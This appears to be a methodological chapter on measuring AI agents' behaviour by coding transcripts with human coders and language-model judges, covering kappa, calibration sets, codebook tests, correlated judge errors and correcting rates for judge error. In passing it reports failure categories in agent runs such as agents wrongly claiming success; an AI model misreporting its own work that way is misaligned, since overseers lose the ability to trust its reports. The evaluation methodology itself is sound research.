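A margin of 15 points requires 28 cases, and a margin of 20 points requires 16. The four human-marked partitions in the published check would give a margin of about 39 points.

Dividing 62 by the prevalence gives the required size of a simple random sample. If the judge's rates in the full data are roughly right, the sample would need about 190 rounds for withdrawal, 240 for partition-setting and 2,600 for threatening language. Coding whole games would raise these numbers by up to 90% if ρ is 0.3. A random sample is practical for partition-setting, and it would test the more common labels at the same time. For threatening language, a random sample would mean labelling nearly the whole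 data set by hand, so oversampling is the only sensible choice.

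## Using language models as coders

At five minutes a round, one person would need 240 hours to code the 2,880 rounds of the negotiation study. A language model is much faster, but researchers then have to show that its labels are good enough to replace human ones.

### From codebook to prompt

Yao and colleagues used a pipeline with four steps:

1. A program turns the codebook into a system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before any data.
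2. The model receives one complete game, with the messages, purchases, rewards and efficiency of all four rounds in order.
3. It returns one entry per round in a fixed format, with each label marked true or false.
4. The researchers compare the model's labels with human labels on a calibration set, here the 40 rounds.

The fixed format lets a program catch some errors. The prompt requires an entry for every round, even one with no labels, so a missing entry means the model skipped that round. But the program can't check whether the labels in a complete, well-formed answer are correct.

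A language model may return no labels for a very long transcript. In *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026) used Gemini 3.1 Pro to label 5,898 failed runs by AI agents. After up to three retries, 1.6% of the runs still had no usable labels, mostly because the transcript exceeded a length limit. The loss is small, but it falls mostly on the longest runs, where agents are probably most likely to repeat themselves or stall. A study of those behaviours should report how many runs it lost this way.

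### Gemini and Opus on the same rounds

For three of the eight labels, Yao and colleagues report results on the 40 rounds from both Gemini with the general rubric and Opus with the specialist one. The published rates and kappas imply these counts:

| Label | Human-marked rounds | Gemini, general rubric | Opus, specialist rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal | 17 | found 7, added 1 (kappa 0.40) | found 15, added 4 (kappa 0.70) |
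| Repair | 6 | found 4, added 15 (kappa 0.12) | found 5, added 11 (kappa 0.30) |
| Project disclosure | 20 | found 16, added 11 (kappa 0.25) | found 19, added 10 (kappa 0.45) |

Opus agreed better than Gemini with the human labels on all three behaviours, and the evidence that it finds more withdrawals is fairly strong. If the two judges were equally good at finding the 17 withdrawals that humans marked, a gap this large would occur at most 4% of the time. The evidence that Opus is more accurate overall is weaker, because it also marked more withdrawals that humans hadn't. Opus must have been right and Gemini wrong in at least eight rounds, and the reverse in at least three. Two equally accurate judges would produce a split that uneven at least 23% of the time. Both calculations treat the rounds as independent, which somewhat overstates the evidence.

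We also can't tell whether the improvement came from the model or the rubric, because both changed together. Opus may be better at recognising why an agent gave way, or the specialist rubric may describe withdrawal more clearly or give the model fewer labels to track. Yao and colleagues could test this by giving Gemini the specialist rubric and Opus the general one, which would take only 20 more calls at one call per game. If Gemini also found about 15 withdrawals with the specialist rubric, the improvement would be due to the rubric, and human coders might benefit from it too.

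Dividing the labels between two judges can also cause problems when a rule links two labels. For example, a repaired misunderstanding doesn't count as misaligned mental models. If Gemini, which assigns that label, classifies a misunderstanding as repaired, but Opus, which assigns the repair label, detects no uptake, the round gets neither label even though both judges detected the misunderstanding. A program could find such conflicts if each judge also reported whether it detected a misunderstanding.

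### Choosing a judge on the rounds that test it

If researchers try several judges on a calibration set and keep the one with the highest kappa, that kappa will tend to overstate the judge's agreement in other rounds, because part of its lead is usually due to chance.

Suppose two judges are equally good, and each judge's kappa, measured on 40 rounds, has a standard error of 0.12. If their errors are independent, the higher kappa will exceed the true value by about 0.07 on average. With six equally good judges, the highest will exceed it by about 0.15 on average. This bias is smaller when the judges tend to make the same mistakes, because their scores then differ less by chance.

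Yao and colleagues don't explain how they chose the judge for each label. For withdrawal, the two kappas differ by 0.30, which is too much for the choice between two judges to matter much. Repeated revision of the rubrics is a bigger concern. The general rubric is version 3 and the specialist rubric is version 6, and if the researchers revised either after looking at the 40 rounds, the published kappas are probably too high. However, they describe the rounds as held out, which suggests that they kept the rounds apart from at least some of this work.

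Shi and colleagues revised their judge's instructions over 14 rounds, using 182 runs that people had labelled, and then reported a kappa of 0.51 on the same runs. They also reported an average of 0.61 for the six categories on which the judge scored at least 0.5. Selection raises that average twice, because both the wording of the instructions and the list of categories depend on the runs that supply the score.

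As with human coders, the best solution is to report agreement on games that were not used to choose the judge. The researchers could label new games afterwards or hold some back, as the MAST researchers did. If no more human labels are available, they can choose the judge using nine of the ten games, test it on the tenth, and repeat this until each game has served as the test. This corrects for the choice between judges, but not for a rubric whose writers had already read all ten games.

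### Testing whether a model follows the rules

A model can agree with human coders without following the codebook. Halterman and Keith (2024), in *Codebook LLMs*, give the example of "protest", which one project defines to include rallies in support of a person or cause and another defines to exclude them. A model that relies on the ordinary meaning of the word will label these rallies the same way for both projects, and the labels will be wrong for at least one. The category "withdrawal" carries the same risk, since a model may have learnt the word mainly from descriptions of people who stop talking.

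Halterman and Keith therefore devised seven behavioural tests, in which researchers change the codebook or the text in a controlled way and check whether the labels respond as they should. Four of the tests need no human labels:

- The model returns only labels that exist in the codebook.
- Given a definition copied from the codebook, it names the right category.
- Given an example copied from the codebook, it does the same.
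- Its labels stay the same when the categories appear in a different order.

The other three tests need texts whose correct labels are known. One replaces the category names with neutral ones such as "LABEL_1", and another swaps the names among the definitions. The third checks exclusion criteria and is the most useful for a codebook with as many exclusions as the negotiation study's.

In the exclusion test, the researchers add an arbitrary rule to a category: "This category does not apply if the document discusses an elephant". They also add a sentence about supporting elephants to the text. Combining the original and altered versions gives four cases:

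| | Original text | Text that mentions elephants |
|---|---|---|
| **Original codebook** | label applies | label applies |
| **Codebook with the elephant rule** | label applies | label does not apply |

A model passes only if it is right in all four cases. A model that ignores the rule would be right in three, so its average of 75% would look good. A model that drops the label whenever a text contains an odd sentence would also be right in three, failing only when the text mentions elephants and the codebook doesn't contain the rule. Because the rule is absurd, the model can't get the right answer from its general knowledge.

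Halterman and Keith ran this test on two small models, Mistral-7B and Llama-8B, with a 12-category codebook for political violence in Pakistan, and both models did poorly. Mistral-7B showed the same weakness with a real exclusion in a codebook for party manifestos. The category for supporting welfare explicitly excluded education, yet the model applied it to a sentence in favour of education funding. Training on human-coded examples raised Mistral-7B's score on the Pakistan data from 0.53 to 0.82 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the training set contained nearly 21,000 examples, far more than most studies of agents' transcripts could label.

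To adapt the test to withdrawal, a researcher could add the rule "do not use this label if an agent mentions the weather" and insert a remark about rain into rounds that clearly contain a withdrawal. If the researcher tested the real exclusion for kept agreements instead, a changed label would not show which rule the judge had applied, because adding an agreement to a round also changes the evidence about whether an agent retreated.

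### Better codebooks and unstable answers

*When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough* (He, Brandt and colleagues, 2026) adapted three of these tests. Four open models coded news reports, choosing one of 15 labels for what one political actor did to another. The rules make fine distinctions. When an activist announces a hunger strike against the security forces, the label is "threaten". Carrying out the strike is "protest", and ending it after negotiations is "yield".

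He and colleagues measured performance with macro-F1. F1 combines precision and recall in a number from 0 to 1, and macro-F1 averages it over the categories, so rare categories count as much as common ones. With only the category names, the four models averaged 0.457. Adding short definitions raised the average to 0.574, and adding examples and rules for difficult cases raised it to 0.633. All four models did best with the fullest codebook.

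The researchers then reversed the order of the entries in the fullest codebook, without changing the definitions, and had the models code 312 of the reports again. On average, about 66 of each model's labels changed (21.2%). Accuracy alone would not have shown this instability. Accuracy rose only from 0.619 to 0.625, because the reversal corrected about as many labels as it made wrong.

When the categories had neutral names, models given the full codebook scored 0.519 on a version of F1 that weights categories by size, while models given only worked examples and no definitions scored 0.152. The models were therefore using the definitions to some extent. However, the score with the full codebook fell to 0.081 when He and colleagues swapped the names among the definitions. In one case, the definition of a threat was named "aid", so the correct code for a report that North Korea had threatened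 to shell a Christmas tree was "aid", but a model still answered "threaten".

The result for swapped names is hard to interpret because the prompts' general instructions still contained some of the original names. A model could have been following those names instead of its ordinary understanding of the words. The order test doesn't have this problem. Its main limitation is that all four models were small (7 to 9 billion parameters). Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 are much more capable and may be much more stable, but Yao and colleagues don't report testing whether they are.

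The researchers could test this by reversing the order of the eight entries and recoding the ten calibration games, which would take only ten calls per judge and no human labelling. If few labels changed, readers could be more confident in the rest. If many changed, the researchers could code every game in both orders and have people read the rounds where the two sets of labels differ.

### Which behaviours a model codes well

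*Who Am I, and Who Else Is Here?* gives a useful comparison, because its six categories range from nearly mechanical to quite loose. Groups of language models discussed projects such as a food-delivery app, producing 13,786 messages. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each coded all of them, and one person coded 609. The kappas were as follows:

| A message receives the label if it… | Person and Gemini | Gemini and Sonnet |
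|---|---|---|
| has under 15 words and no substantive content | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| assigns a task to another agent by name | 0.80 | 0.71 |
| names at least two specific technologies | 0.79 | 0.73 |
| names an agent and expresses agreement | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| responds to the failure of a crashed agent | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| comments on the process of the conversation | 0.56 | 0.77 |

Agreement between the model and the human coder is generally higher when more of a category's definition can be checked without interpretation. Short, empty messages, such as the published example "Got it.", have a 15-word limit that any coder can check. The category for comments on process has no such test. Its example includes the sentence "All agents are aligned and standing by for client approval", which one coder could read as a comment on the conversation and another as news about the project.

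The label for responding to a crashed agent doesn't fit the pattern so well. Its rule sounds simple, since the message must refer to that agent specifically, but the human check showed that coders had also counted messages that merely addressed everyone in the group by name. The study filtered these out before calculating the kappa of 0.63. That figure also depends on very few cases, since only 166 messages in the final data have this label, which suggests about seven in the human sample.

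The negotiation labels follow a similar pattern, since threats and fairness appeals have higher kappas than repair. Project disclosure is an exception, probably because it has many fine-grained exclusion rules. A program can check mechanical conditions, such as word limits, and the model can assess the rest.

*Who Am I, and Who Else Is Here?* kept a label only if both models had given it. This rule removes many false labels but misses more true cases than either model alone. If each model finds 80% of the cases and their misses are independent, only 64% of the cases will get a label from both. The kappas for human agreement compare the human coder with Gemini alone, so they don't measure the accuracy of the combined labels. The study repeated its analysis with labels that either model had given, and its main conclusions held.

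### Revising one category at a time

Revising the rule for one category can affect others when models do the coding, too. Shi and colleagues studied this while tuning their judge. Two three-person panels had labelled the 182 failed runs for behaviours such as wrongly claiming success or running out of time, with a kappa of 0.66 between the panels. The judge could assign each run up to three of 12 categories and had to cite evidence for each one it chose.

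Shi and colleagues found that edits worked only when they changed one category at a time. Tightening the rule for "false success claim" reliably moved doubtful cases out of that category. But when they changed an unrelated category in the same revision, cases tended to accumulate in "unverified claim", a neighbouring category. The limit of three choices may explain part of this, because choosing one category can leave no room for another. The negotiation judge has no such limit, but its codebook has many cross-references, so a change to one label could still affect another.

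Suppose the researchers tighten the uptake rule for repair and, in the same revision, allow some agreed splits to count as withdrawal. If repairs then fall by 100 and withdrawals rise by 60, they won't know how many rounds changed label because of each rule. They could find out by changing the repair rule first, recoding the sample and checking all eight labels before changing the withdrawal rule.

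Longer instructions didn't always help. When Shi and colleagues gave the judge lengthy instructions to put the timeout category ahead of others, it never chose that category, and kappa was 0, compared with 0.48 for the original short text. Asking about each category in a separate call took 12 times as many calls and worked less well than presenting the whole list, apparently because the list forced the judge to choose between categories.

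Smaller questions may still work despite that last result. He and colleagues report that an older system reached a macro-F1 of 0.824 on the same news reports, compared with 0.633 for prompting with the full codebook. The older system tests statements drawn from the codebook and combines the answers in a decision tree. It also used a different kind of model, so its advantage may not come from the tree. For withdrawal, a single prompt seems worth comparing with a separate question for each criterion.

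### When the coders are all models

Two people who independently give the same label probably saw the same thing in the transcript, but two models may agree because they make the same mistake. The models have been trained on much of the same text and usually receive the same prompt, so an ambiguous sentence can lead both to the same wrong label.

In a hypothetical set of 100 negotiation rounds, human coders correctly mark 30 as containing a repair. Two models count every request for clarification as a repair, and both mark the same 50 rounds, including those 30. The models agree perfectly with each other, with a kappa of 1, but each has a kappa of only 0.60 with the human labels. Adding a third model that makes the same error would make the coding look more reliable without making it more accurate.

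In *Who Am I, and Who Else Is Here?*, the two models agreed with each other more than Gemini agreed with the human coder. Agreement on comments about process was 0.77 between the models but only 0.56 between Gemini and the human. For the crashed agent, the figures were 0.86 and 0.63. The gap does not prove that the models were wrong, because a single human coder can be idiosyncratic. But the human check revealed mistaken labels for messages addressed to the whole group, which the high agreement between the models had given no reason to suspect.

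Models that share notes are even less independent. *Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them* (Cemri, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up to MAST, describes a system that reads an agent system's transcripts and writes a list of failure categories for it. Before the system accepts a list, four model coders apply it to five new transcripts. They first look for errors separately, then reconcile their findings, assign categories and discuss disagreements. They also build up a shared store of decision rules, examples and pairs of categories they have confused.

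The system accepts the list of categories if the list covers enough of the errors and the average kappa between pairs of coders reaches 0.75 for broad areas of failure. Otherwise it revises the categories and tries again, for up to five rounds. Discussion and shared notes can improve a codebook, but they also push the coders towards the same answers. Several attempts on five transcripts each also make it more likely that kappa reaches the threshold by chance. Cemri and colleagues say this check shows that coders can apply the categories consistently, not that the categories are correct.

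They tested correctness separately, on 117 transcripts that four software engineers had already annotated. A panel of different models, using the categories that the system had written, reached a kappa of 0.682 with the engineers' labels for broad areas of failure. Four copies of GPT-5.4 reached 0.625 under the same procedure, so mixing models seems to help a little. The mixed panel reached only 0.516 with categories that people had written for those transcripts, so the choice of categories made a larger difference than the choice of models.

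Human labels can be wrong too. Halterman and Keith read samples of Mistral-7B's answers and judged the existing human label wrong in 4% to 10% of cases, depending on the dataset. People who check a model's coding should therefore code the sample themselves before they see the model's answers, as the experts who checked 50 CooperBench runs did. They should then reread the disagreements without assuming that either the model or the human coder is right.

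### Checking labels against the passages

Rereading is much quicker when each label comes with the passage that supports it. Shi and colleagues' annotators used Docent, a tool for inspecting and annotating agents' transcripts. It let them read the task, the test results and the full record of the run together, mark each category as present or absent, and write an explanation citing specific evidence. QualAnalyzer, described earlier, similarly lets reviewers trace a model's labels.

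Yao and colleagues publish their games in an online explorer, where readers can look up purchases, rewards and outcomes. Tracing a label to its evidence is harder, because the researchers instruct Gemini, in the printed prompt, to return no explanations. Where Gemini assigned the example labels, the comments printed beside them must therefore come from a different prompt or a later step. These comments may interpret the rounds well, but they aren't evidence of why Gemini chose the labels.

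Halterman and Keith caution that the explanation a model gives with its label may not reflect how it reached the answer. A quotation is easier to verify because a program can confirm that the quoted words occur in the right round and that the right agent wrote them. A person then needs to decide only whether the words meet the criterion. For withdrawal, the model could return one quotation for the agent's fear and another for the plan it gave up, along with the final purchase.

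A reviewer who follows these links will find false labels but not missed ones, because a round without a label has no passage to open. Gemini marked eight withdrawals in the 40 rounds, and seven of them also have the human label. A reviewer who checked only those eight would have found Gemini right nearly 90% of the time. To find the ten withdrawals it missed, someone would have had to read rounds it left unmarked.

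## What the labels can support, and what to report

Two coders can apply a poor definition identically, so high agreement doesn't make a label valid.

### Perfect agreement on a doubtful label

In *AgentRoom*, Cho and Lee (2026) studied coding agents that share a workspace, claim files and send one another messages. They wanted to know whether a lone agent gives up more often than a pair, leaving a one-file stub and exiting early. A script labelled each run with a quality score below 0.3 as "1-file abandonment" if the run lasted under 200 seconds or left at most two source files, and as "infrastructure failure" otherwise. The script always gives the same run the same label, so agreement between coders is trivially κ = 1, as Cho and Lee note.

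The label "abandonment" still doesn't fit every run it is applied to. On one task, a financial ledger with a limit of 600 seconds, the script found two abandonments among 21 pairs of GPT-5.4 agents. Cho and Lee's results for other thresholds imply that both runs left exactly two files and lasted at least 300 seconds. They also report that every abandonment either ended within 150 seconds or used the full time, so these two pairs must have worked, perhaps badly, for the full 600 seconds. Cho and Lee believe that GPT-5.4 tends to put a whole program in one file, so the file count may partly reflect its style.

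The definition also affects the size of the result. The odds of abandonment on this task are 24.2 times as high for a lone agent as for a pair if the file limit is one, but only 6.3 times as high if it is three. Pairs do better under every threshold Cho and Lee tried, so the direction of the result is much more reliable than its size.

One way to test a label's validity is to remove the cause of the behaviour and see whether the label disappears. Yao and colleagues ran 120 extra games in which Qwen 3.5 Flash and GPT-5 mini could see each other's projects from the start. Misaligned mental models fell from 37.5% of rounds to 1.0%, while agreement abandonment hardly changed (14.8% to 13.8%). This is good evidence for both labels, because seeing a partner's projects should prevent misunderstandings about them but gives an agent no new reason to keep its word. The agents still volunteered project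 details in 61.3% of rounds, so misunderstandings didn't fall merely because the agents had stopped discussing their projects.

The experiment also provides more evidence about causes than the labels can. Overdraws fell by about a third, from 12.3% of rounds to 8.1%. Misunderstandings about projects probably cause some overdraws, but most in this pairing must have other causes.

A similar test for withdrawal could remove the penalty for overdrawing, for example by dividing scarce resources in proportion to requests. Agents would then have much less to fear from a clash. If the judge still marked withdrawal in a third of rounds, the label would probably be measuring something other than fear.

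### Results that follow from the definitions

The judge marked withdrawal in 66.4% of suboptimal rounds, which avoided an overdraw but fell short of the best joint reward, and in 11.9% of optimal rounds. The definition of withdrawal creates part of this difference, so the difference alone doesn't show that withdrawal greatly reduces agents' reward. The label requires that a more valuable plan was feasible, and the rules let the judge use "outcome metadata" to decide whether one was. The judge also received each round's rewards and efficiency.

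If "more valuable" refers to the pair's total, every suboptimal round meets this condition and no optimal round can. The label would then be more common in suboptimal rounds even if agents retreated equally often in both. The judge can't have applied this reading consistently, because it marked withdrawal in about 180 of the roughly 1,500 optimal rounds. Some of these labels may be correct if "valuable" refers to the agent's own reward, since a pair can reach its highest total while one agent gives up a plan that would have earned that agent more.

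Comparisons among suboptimal rounds avoid this problem. A better joint plan existed in all of them, so the condition can't explain why the judge marked two-thirds and not the rest. If the labels are accurate, retreating is a common way to lose reward compared with, say, miscalculating or overlooking the better plan. Yao and colleagues also found that withdrawal was more common in suboptimal rounds where a pair had changed its previous purchases and still fallen short than in the others. That result is more informative, but it has a smaller problem of the same kind, because the rules accept an earlier failure as a reason for fear and the comparison group presumably includes first rounds, which have no earlier failure.

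The judge marked partition-setting in only 1.6% of overdrawn rounds, but this can't show that agreeing on a partition prevents overdraws, because the label is almost completely circular in those rounds. It requires purchases that respect the division, and two agents that buy different resources can't overdraw together. An agreed division that ends in an overdraw therefore usually doesn't qualify for the label.

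The difference between optimal rounds (43.9%) and suboptimal ones (7.9%) is more interesting, because agents can respect a division in either kind of round. However, the level of conflict in the scenario may explain part of the difference. In games between copies of the same model, pairs reached the joint maximum in 70.2% of rounds when their interests were fully compatible and in 33.0% when they conflicted most. Separate areas are presumably also easier to find when interests are compatible. Comparing rounds with and without a partition at each level of conflict would reduce this problem.

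An experiment's design, like a definition, can make a result almost certain in advance. Cho and Lee coded six runs by hand for collaborative behaviours, such as claiming a module and apologising for editing a teammate's file. They report that agents in a shared workspace showed none of these behaviours when they had neither the message channel nor the collaboration prompt. But an agent that can't send messages can hardly apologise to a teammate, so some of the behaviours were almost certain to be absent.

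Selection can also create a pattern over time. Zhu, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus*, examined six systems in which agents discuss medical questions. One of their ten categories is authority bias, preferring an opinion for its source or style without checking it against the case. They report that it rises from 35.30% at the first step where a system combines the agents' opinions to 68.75% by the third. But at least three of the systems stop once the agents agree, so the later steps contain the cases that were hardest to settle. The bias may grow during a discussion, or it may be more common in disputed cases. Comparing the first and third steps of the same cases would help separate the two explanations.

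### Coding without knowing the outcome

Researchers can avoid much of the circularity by dividing the work between a coder who doesn't know the outcome and a program that uses it. For withdrawal, the coder would read the messages and private reasoning up to the purchase, and record whether an agent dropped a plan because it feared a clash. The program would calculate whether a better purchase had been available. The researchers could then test whether agents earn less in rounds with a withdrawal, and might find that they don't.

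For partition-setting, the coder would record only whether both agents accepted a division, and the program would check whether their purchases followed it. If agents agreed on 800 divisions and broke 40 of them, the 5% failure rate would be a real finding.

Agreement abandonment is harder to code this way, because the coder has to compare a promise with a purchase, and a coder who sees both agents' purchases can tell whether there was an overdraw. One solution is to have one coder judge agent A's promise from the messages and only A's purchase, and a different coder judge agent B's promise from the messages and only B's purchase.

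The researchers could also easily test how much the outcome influences the existing judge by rerunning the ten calibration games without rewards and efficiency and counting the labels that change. Or they could keep the messages and change one purchase so that the round overdraws. A repair label should usually stay the same, since an agent can accept a correction and then buy something else. Yet the judge marked repair in only 0.9% of overdrawn rounds, or about four. Yao and colleagues attribute this to the requirement that the partner visibly takes up the correction. They may be right, but the judge may also be less likely to label uptake when its input shows that the round failed.

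The debates studied by Pitre and colleagues are a useful example of how much the coding procedure can matter. The 500 successful debates, 91.2% of which contained at least one error, averaged 2.4 errors each. The model that coded them saw neither the outcome nor the correct answer. Pitre and colleagues compared these with failed debates:

| Error | Successful debates | Failed debates |
|---|---|---|
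| Reasoning | 35% | 35% |
| Tools and evidence | 39% | 38% |
| Recovery | 37% | 94% |
| Consensus | 51% | 93% |
| Premature consensus (one type of consensus error) | 20% | 71% |

The paper concludes that the important difference between successful and failed debates is whether agents recover from their mistakes, not whether they make them. But its appendix shows that the model labelled the two groups using different procedures. For successful debates, it listed errors supported by quotations and could return an empty list. For failed debates, the prompt asked how each agent had "contributed to failure" and requested a sentence on why the debate had failed. A second prompt then asked for several failure tags. Asking a model to explain a failure will probably lead it to find fault with the agents.

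Pitre and colleagues acknowledge this and interpret only large gaps. They found communication errors in 34.6% of successful debates but 18.4% of failed ones, and attribute the difference mainly to minor faults detected only with the outcome-blind prompt. If so, the choice of prompt can shift a rate by about 16 percentage points.

Another test in the same appendix casts more doubt on the large gaps. Pitre and colleagues took 152 questions, each with one debate that had ended correctly and one that had not, and had a model code all 304 debates with the outcomes hidden. The model found premature consensus in 134 debates, "split nearly evenly" between correct and incorrect ones. Failed recovery after a disagreement was also split nearly evenly. They had to rewrite the definition of failed recovery for this test because the original referred to the correct final answer.

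We can't tell how much of the original gap came from the prompt, because the second test used a different model and stricter conditions for premature consensus. Matching by question also removed the effect of difficulty, and hard questions may produce both early agreement and wrong answers. Random coding errors would shrink a real gap but are unlikely to hide one of 50 points, since two separate codings for premature consensus agreed on 81.2% of debates (κ = 0.62). The finding that successful debates contain many errors is therefore better supported than the finding that premature consensus is much rarer in them.

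A coder may work out the outcome even when it is hidden. A capable model coding a transcript can often find the right answer to an exam question or add up two purchases. Human coders can also know the outcome. Zhu and colleagues showed their medical experts the correct answer to every question, but told them to judge the process and warned that a flawed process can still produce a correct answer. The experts needed the answer to recognise when a group had suppressed a correct minority view, but they could have judged some other categories, such as unresolved conflicts, without it.

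### Correcting a rate for the judge's errors

A judge's reported rate includes both true cases and false labels. Sensitivity and specificity, measured on the calibration set, help to separate the two. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the judge finds, and specificity is the share of other rounds that it leaves unmarked. If we treat the human labels as the truth, Opus found 15 of 17 withdrawals (sensitivity 0.882) and left 19 of the other 23 rounds unmarked (specificity 0.826).

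If T is the true rate, the judge should report:

reported rate = T × sensitivity + (1 − T) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for T gives:

T = (reported rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For withdrawal, this is (0.326 + 0.826 − 1) / (0.882 + 0.826 − 1), so the reported 32.6% becomes about 21.5%. There would be about 620 true withdrawals among the 2,880 rounds. Opus would find 547 of them and wrongly mark 393 other rounds, giving the reported total of 940.

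About 42% of the withdrawal labels would then be false, twice the share in the calibration set (4 of 19), because withdrawals would be rarer in the full data.

The corrected rate is very uncertain because sensitivity and specificity were estimated from so few rounds. Its approximate 95% interval runs from 4% to 39%, even if the calibration rounds are independent. That interval includes the original 32.6%, so the correction mainly shows that the true rate could be much lower.

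The same calculation for all five core labels gives:

| Label | True cases found | Other rounds wrongly marked | Reported rate | Corrected rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal | 15 of 17 | 4 of 23 | 32.6% | 21.5% |
| Partition-setting | 2 of 4 | 1 of 36 | 25.8% | 48.7% |
| Repair | 5 of 6 | 11 of 34 | 23.8% | −16.8% |
| Misaligned mental models | 11 of 16 | 4 of 24 | 21.4% | 9.1% |
| Agreement abandonment | 6 of 8 | 3 of 32 | 17.1% | 11.7% |

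The calculation for repair gives a negative rate, which is impossible. In the calibration set, Opus marked a repair in 32% of the rounds that had none. At that rate, it would have marked 32% of the full data even if no agent had ever repaired anything, but it marked only 23.8%. Opus must therefore have wrongly marked repairs less often in the full data than in the calibration set.

Chance could explain this if repairs are almost absent from the full data. But if they occur in a tenth of rounds, 11 or more false labels among 34 would arise only about 2% of the time. It seems more likely that the calibration games, which look unusually difficult, contain more of the clarifying questions that Opus mislabels as repair. Either way, the 40 rounds can't be used to correct the repair rate.

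Correction almost doubles the partition-setting rate, to 48.7%, but this depends on four human-marked rounds. If Gemini had found three of them instead of two, the corrected rate would be 32%, and if it had found only one, 103%. Without a larger calibration set, we can't be sure which of the five behaviours is the most common.

The formula also assumes that the judge makes errors at the same rate in all rounds. In optimal rounds, Opus marked withdrawal 11.9% of the time, which is below its false-label rate of 17.4% in the calibration set, so the corrected rate for those rounds would also be negative. This may be chance, because the calibration set has only four false labels, but we'd also expect it if the judge treated a good result as evidence against withdrawal. Correcting the rates by outcome would require a separate calibration set for each outcome.

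When the judge's error rates are the same in two conditions, comparing the conditions is safer than relying on the rate measured in either one. The reported difference is then the true difference multiplied by sensitivity + specificity − 1, which is 0.71 for withdrawal. A true difference of 20 points would appear as about 14, in the same direction. The labels are therefore better suited to questions such as whether wiping an agent's memory increases withdrawal, provided the judge's error rates are the same with and without the wipe.

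How the researchers chose the calibration set matters too. Zhu and colleagues used Gemini 3 Flash to look for ten kinds of failure in 14,400 cases. For each category, they randomly chose 20 steps that the model had marked and 20 that it hadn't, and three medical experts judged each step. For authority bias, the experts confirmed 13 of the 20 marked steps and found no missed cases among the 20 unmarked ones. These counts give the published sensitivity of 1.000 and specificity of 0.741.

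Putting these figures into the formula would be a mistake. The sample contains equal numbers of marked and unmarked steps, while the model marked 35.30% of first synthesis steps. The formula would reduce that rate to 12.7%. The correct method is to apply the confirmed share to the marked steps and the missed share to the unmarked ones:

0.353 × 13/20 + 0.647 × 0/20 = 0.229

The corrected rate is about 23%, if the model is as accurate at first synthesis steps as in the sample as a whole. Readers can calculate this only because Zhu and colleagues explain how they chose the steps and publish all four counts for every category. The counts also show differences between categories that are lost in the average F1 score of 0.845. The experts confirmed 19 of 20 marked cases of a role that didn't suit the task, but only 12 of 20 marked cases of an agent failing to use specialist knowledge.

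### What to report

A reader needs enough detail to repeat the coding, recalculate the agreement and judge whether the human-coded sample resembles the full data. A paper should therefore include:

- the complete codebook as the coders saw it, including any separate rubric for particular labels;
- the unit of coding, and which evidence the coders could see, especially the outcome;
- how the researchers sampled the units that people coded, and how many separate runs those came from;
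- who coded, including the number of people, their expertise and whether they had helped to write the codebook, or the exact model and prompt;
- whether the coders worked independently, and whether people saw the judge's labels first;
- four counts for each label: the units that both coders marked, those that only the first marked, those that only the second marked, and those that neither marked;
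- an agreement coefficient for each label, with an interval that allows for several units coming from the same run;
- each label's prevalence in the human-coded sample and in the full data;
- agreement before adjudication, and the number of labels that adjudication changed;
- the revision history, including which transcripts prompted each change and which ones the researchers kept aside for the final test.

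The four counts take little space (32 numbers for the eight negotiation labels), and they let readers correct a rate for the judge's errors.

Published schemes differ widely on these points:

| Scheme | Unit | Sample that people coded | People per unit | Could they know the outcome? | Published agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yao and colleagues | Round | 40 rounds from 10 games; selection unexplained | Not given | Not stated; the judge could | Kappa and prevalence for each label |
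| Pitre and colleagues | Debate | 200 random failed debates | Three | Yes, all had failed | Average overlap at two levels of detail |
| Zhu and colleagues | Step, for the check on the judge | 400 steps, 40 per category | Three | Saw the correct answer | Kappa and all four counts for each category |
| Cho and Lee (hand coding) | Run | Six two-agent runs on one task | Not given | Not stated | None |
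| Luan and colleagues | Run | All 536 failed runs | Three, plus an adjudicator | Yes, all had failed | Kappa for each category, before adjudication |
| *The Collaboration Tax* | Run | 100 runs, half of them successful | Four | Scores hidden | Kappa for each behaviour, with the range across pairs |

None of the six papers is best on every item. Zhu and colleagues make it easiest to correct for the judge's errors, though they give both 360 and 330 as the number of logs in an earlier check of their categories. Luan and colleagues explain adjudication most clearly, and *The Collaboration Tax* did the most to keep the outcome from its coders. Yao and colleagues print their general rubric in full but identify revisions only by version number.

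The hand coding in *AgentRoom* has the least documentation, but it also needs less, because a few clear transcripts are enough to show that a behaviour can occur, though not how common it is. Cho and Lee found that agents claimed modules in all six runs and apologised for crossing a file boundary in two. With six independent runs, the 95% intervals are 54% to 100% for claiming and 4% to 78% for apologising. The agents' prompt also included an instruction to claim files but none to apologise. Cho and Lee sensibly describe the apologies as untypical.

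For withdrawal in the negotiation game, a report that follows the list could include a passage like this:

*Claude Opus 4.6 marked withdrawal in 940 of 2,880 rounds (32.6%). In 40 rounds from ten games, 15 had both a human and an Opus label, 2 only a human label, 4 only an Opus label and 19 neither. Kappa was 0.70 (95% interval 0.47 to 0.92, treating rounds as independent). Correcting for these errors gives a rate of 21.5%, with an interval of about 4% to 39%. Opus knew the result of each round, so differences in withdrawal between optimal and suboptimal rounds may partly reflect that knowledge.*
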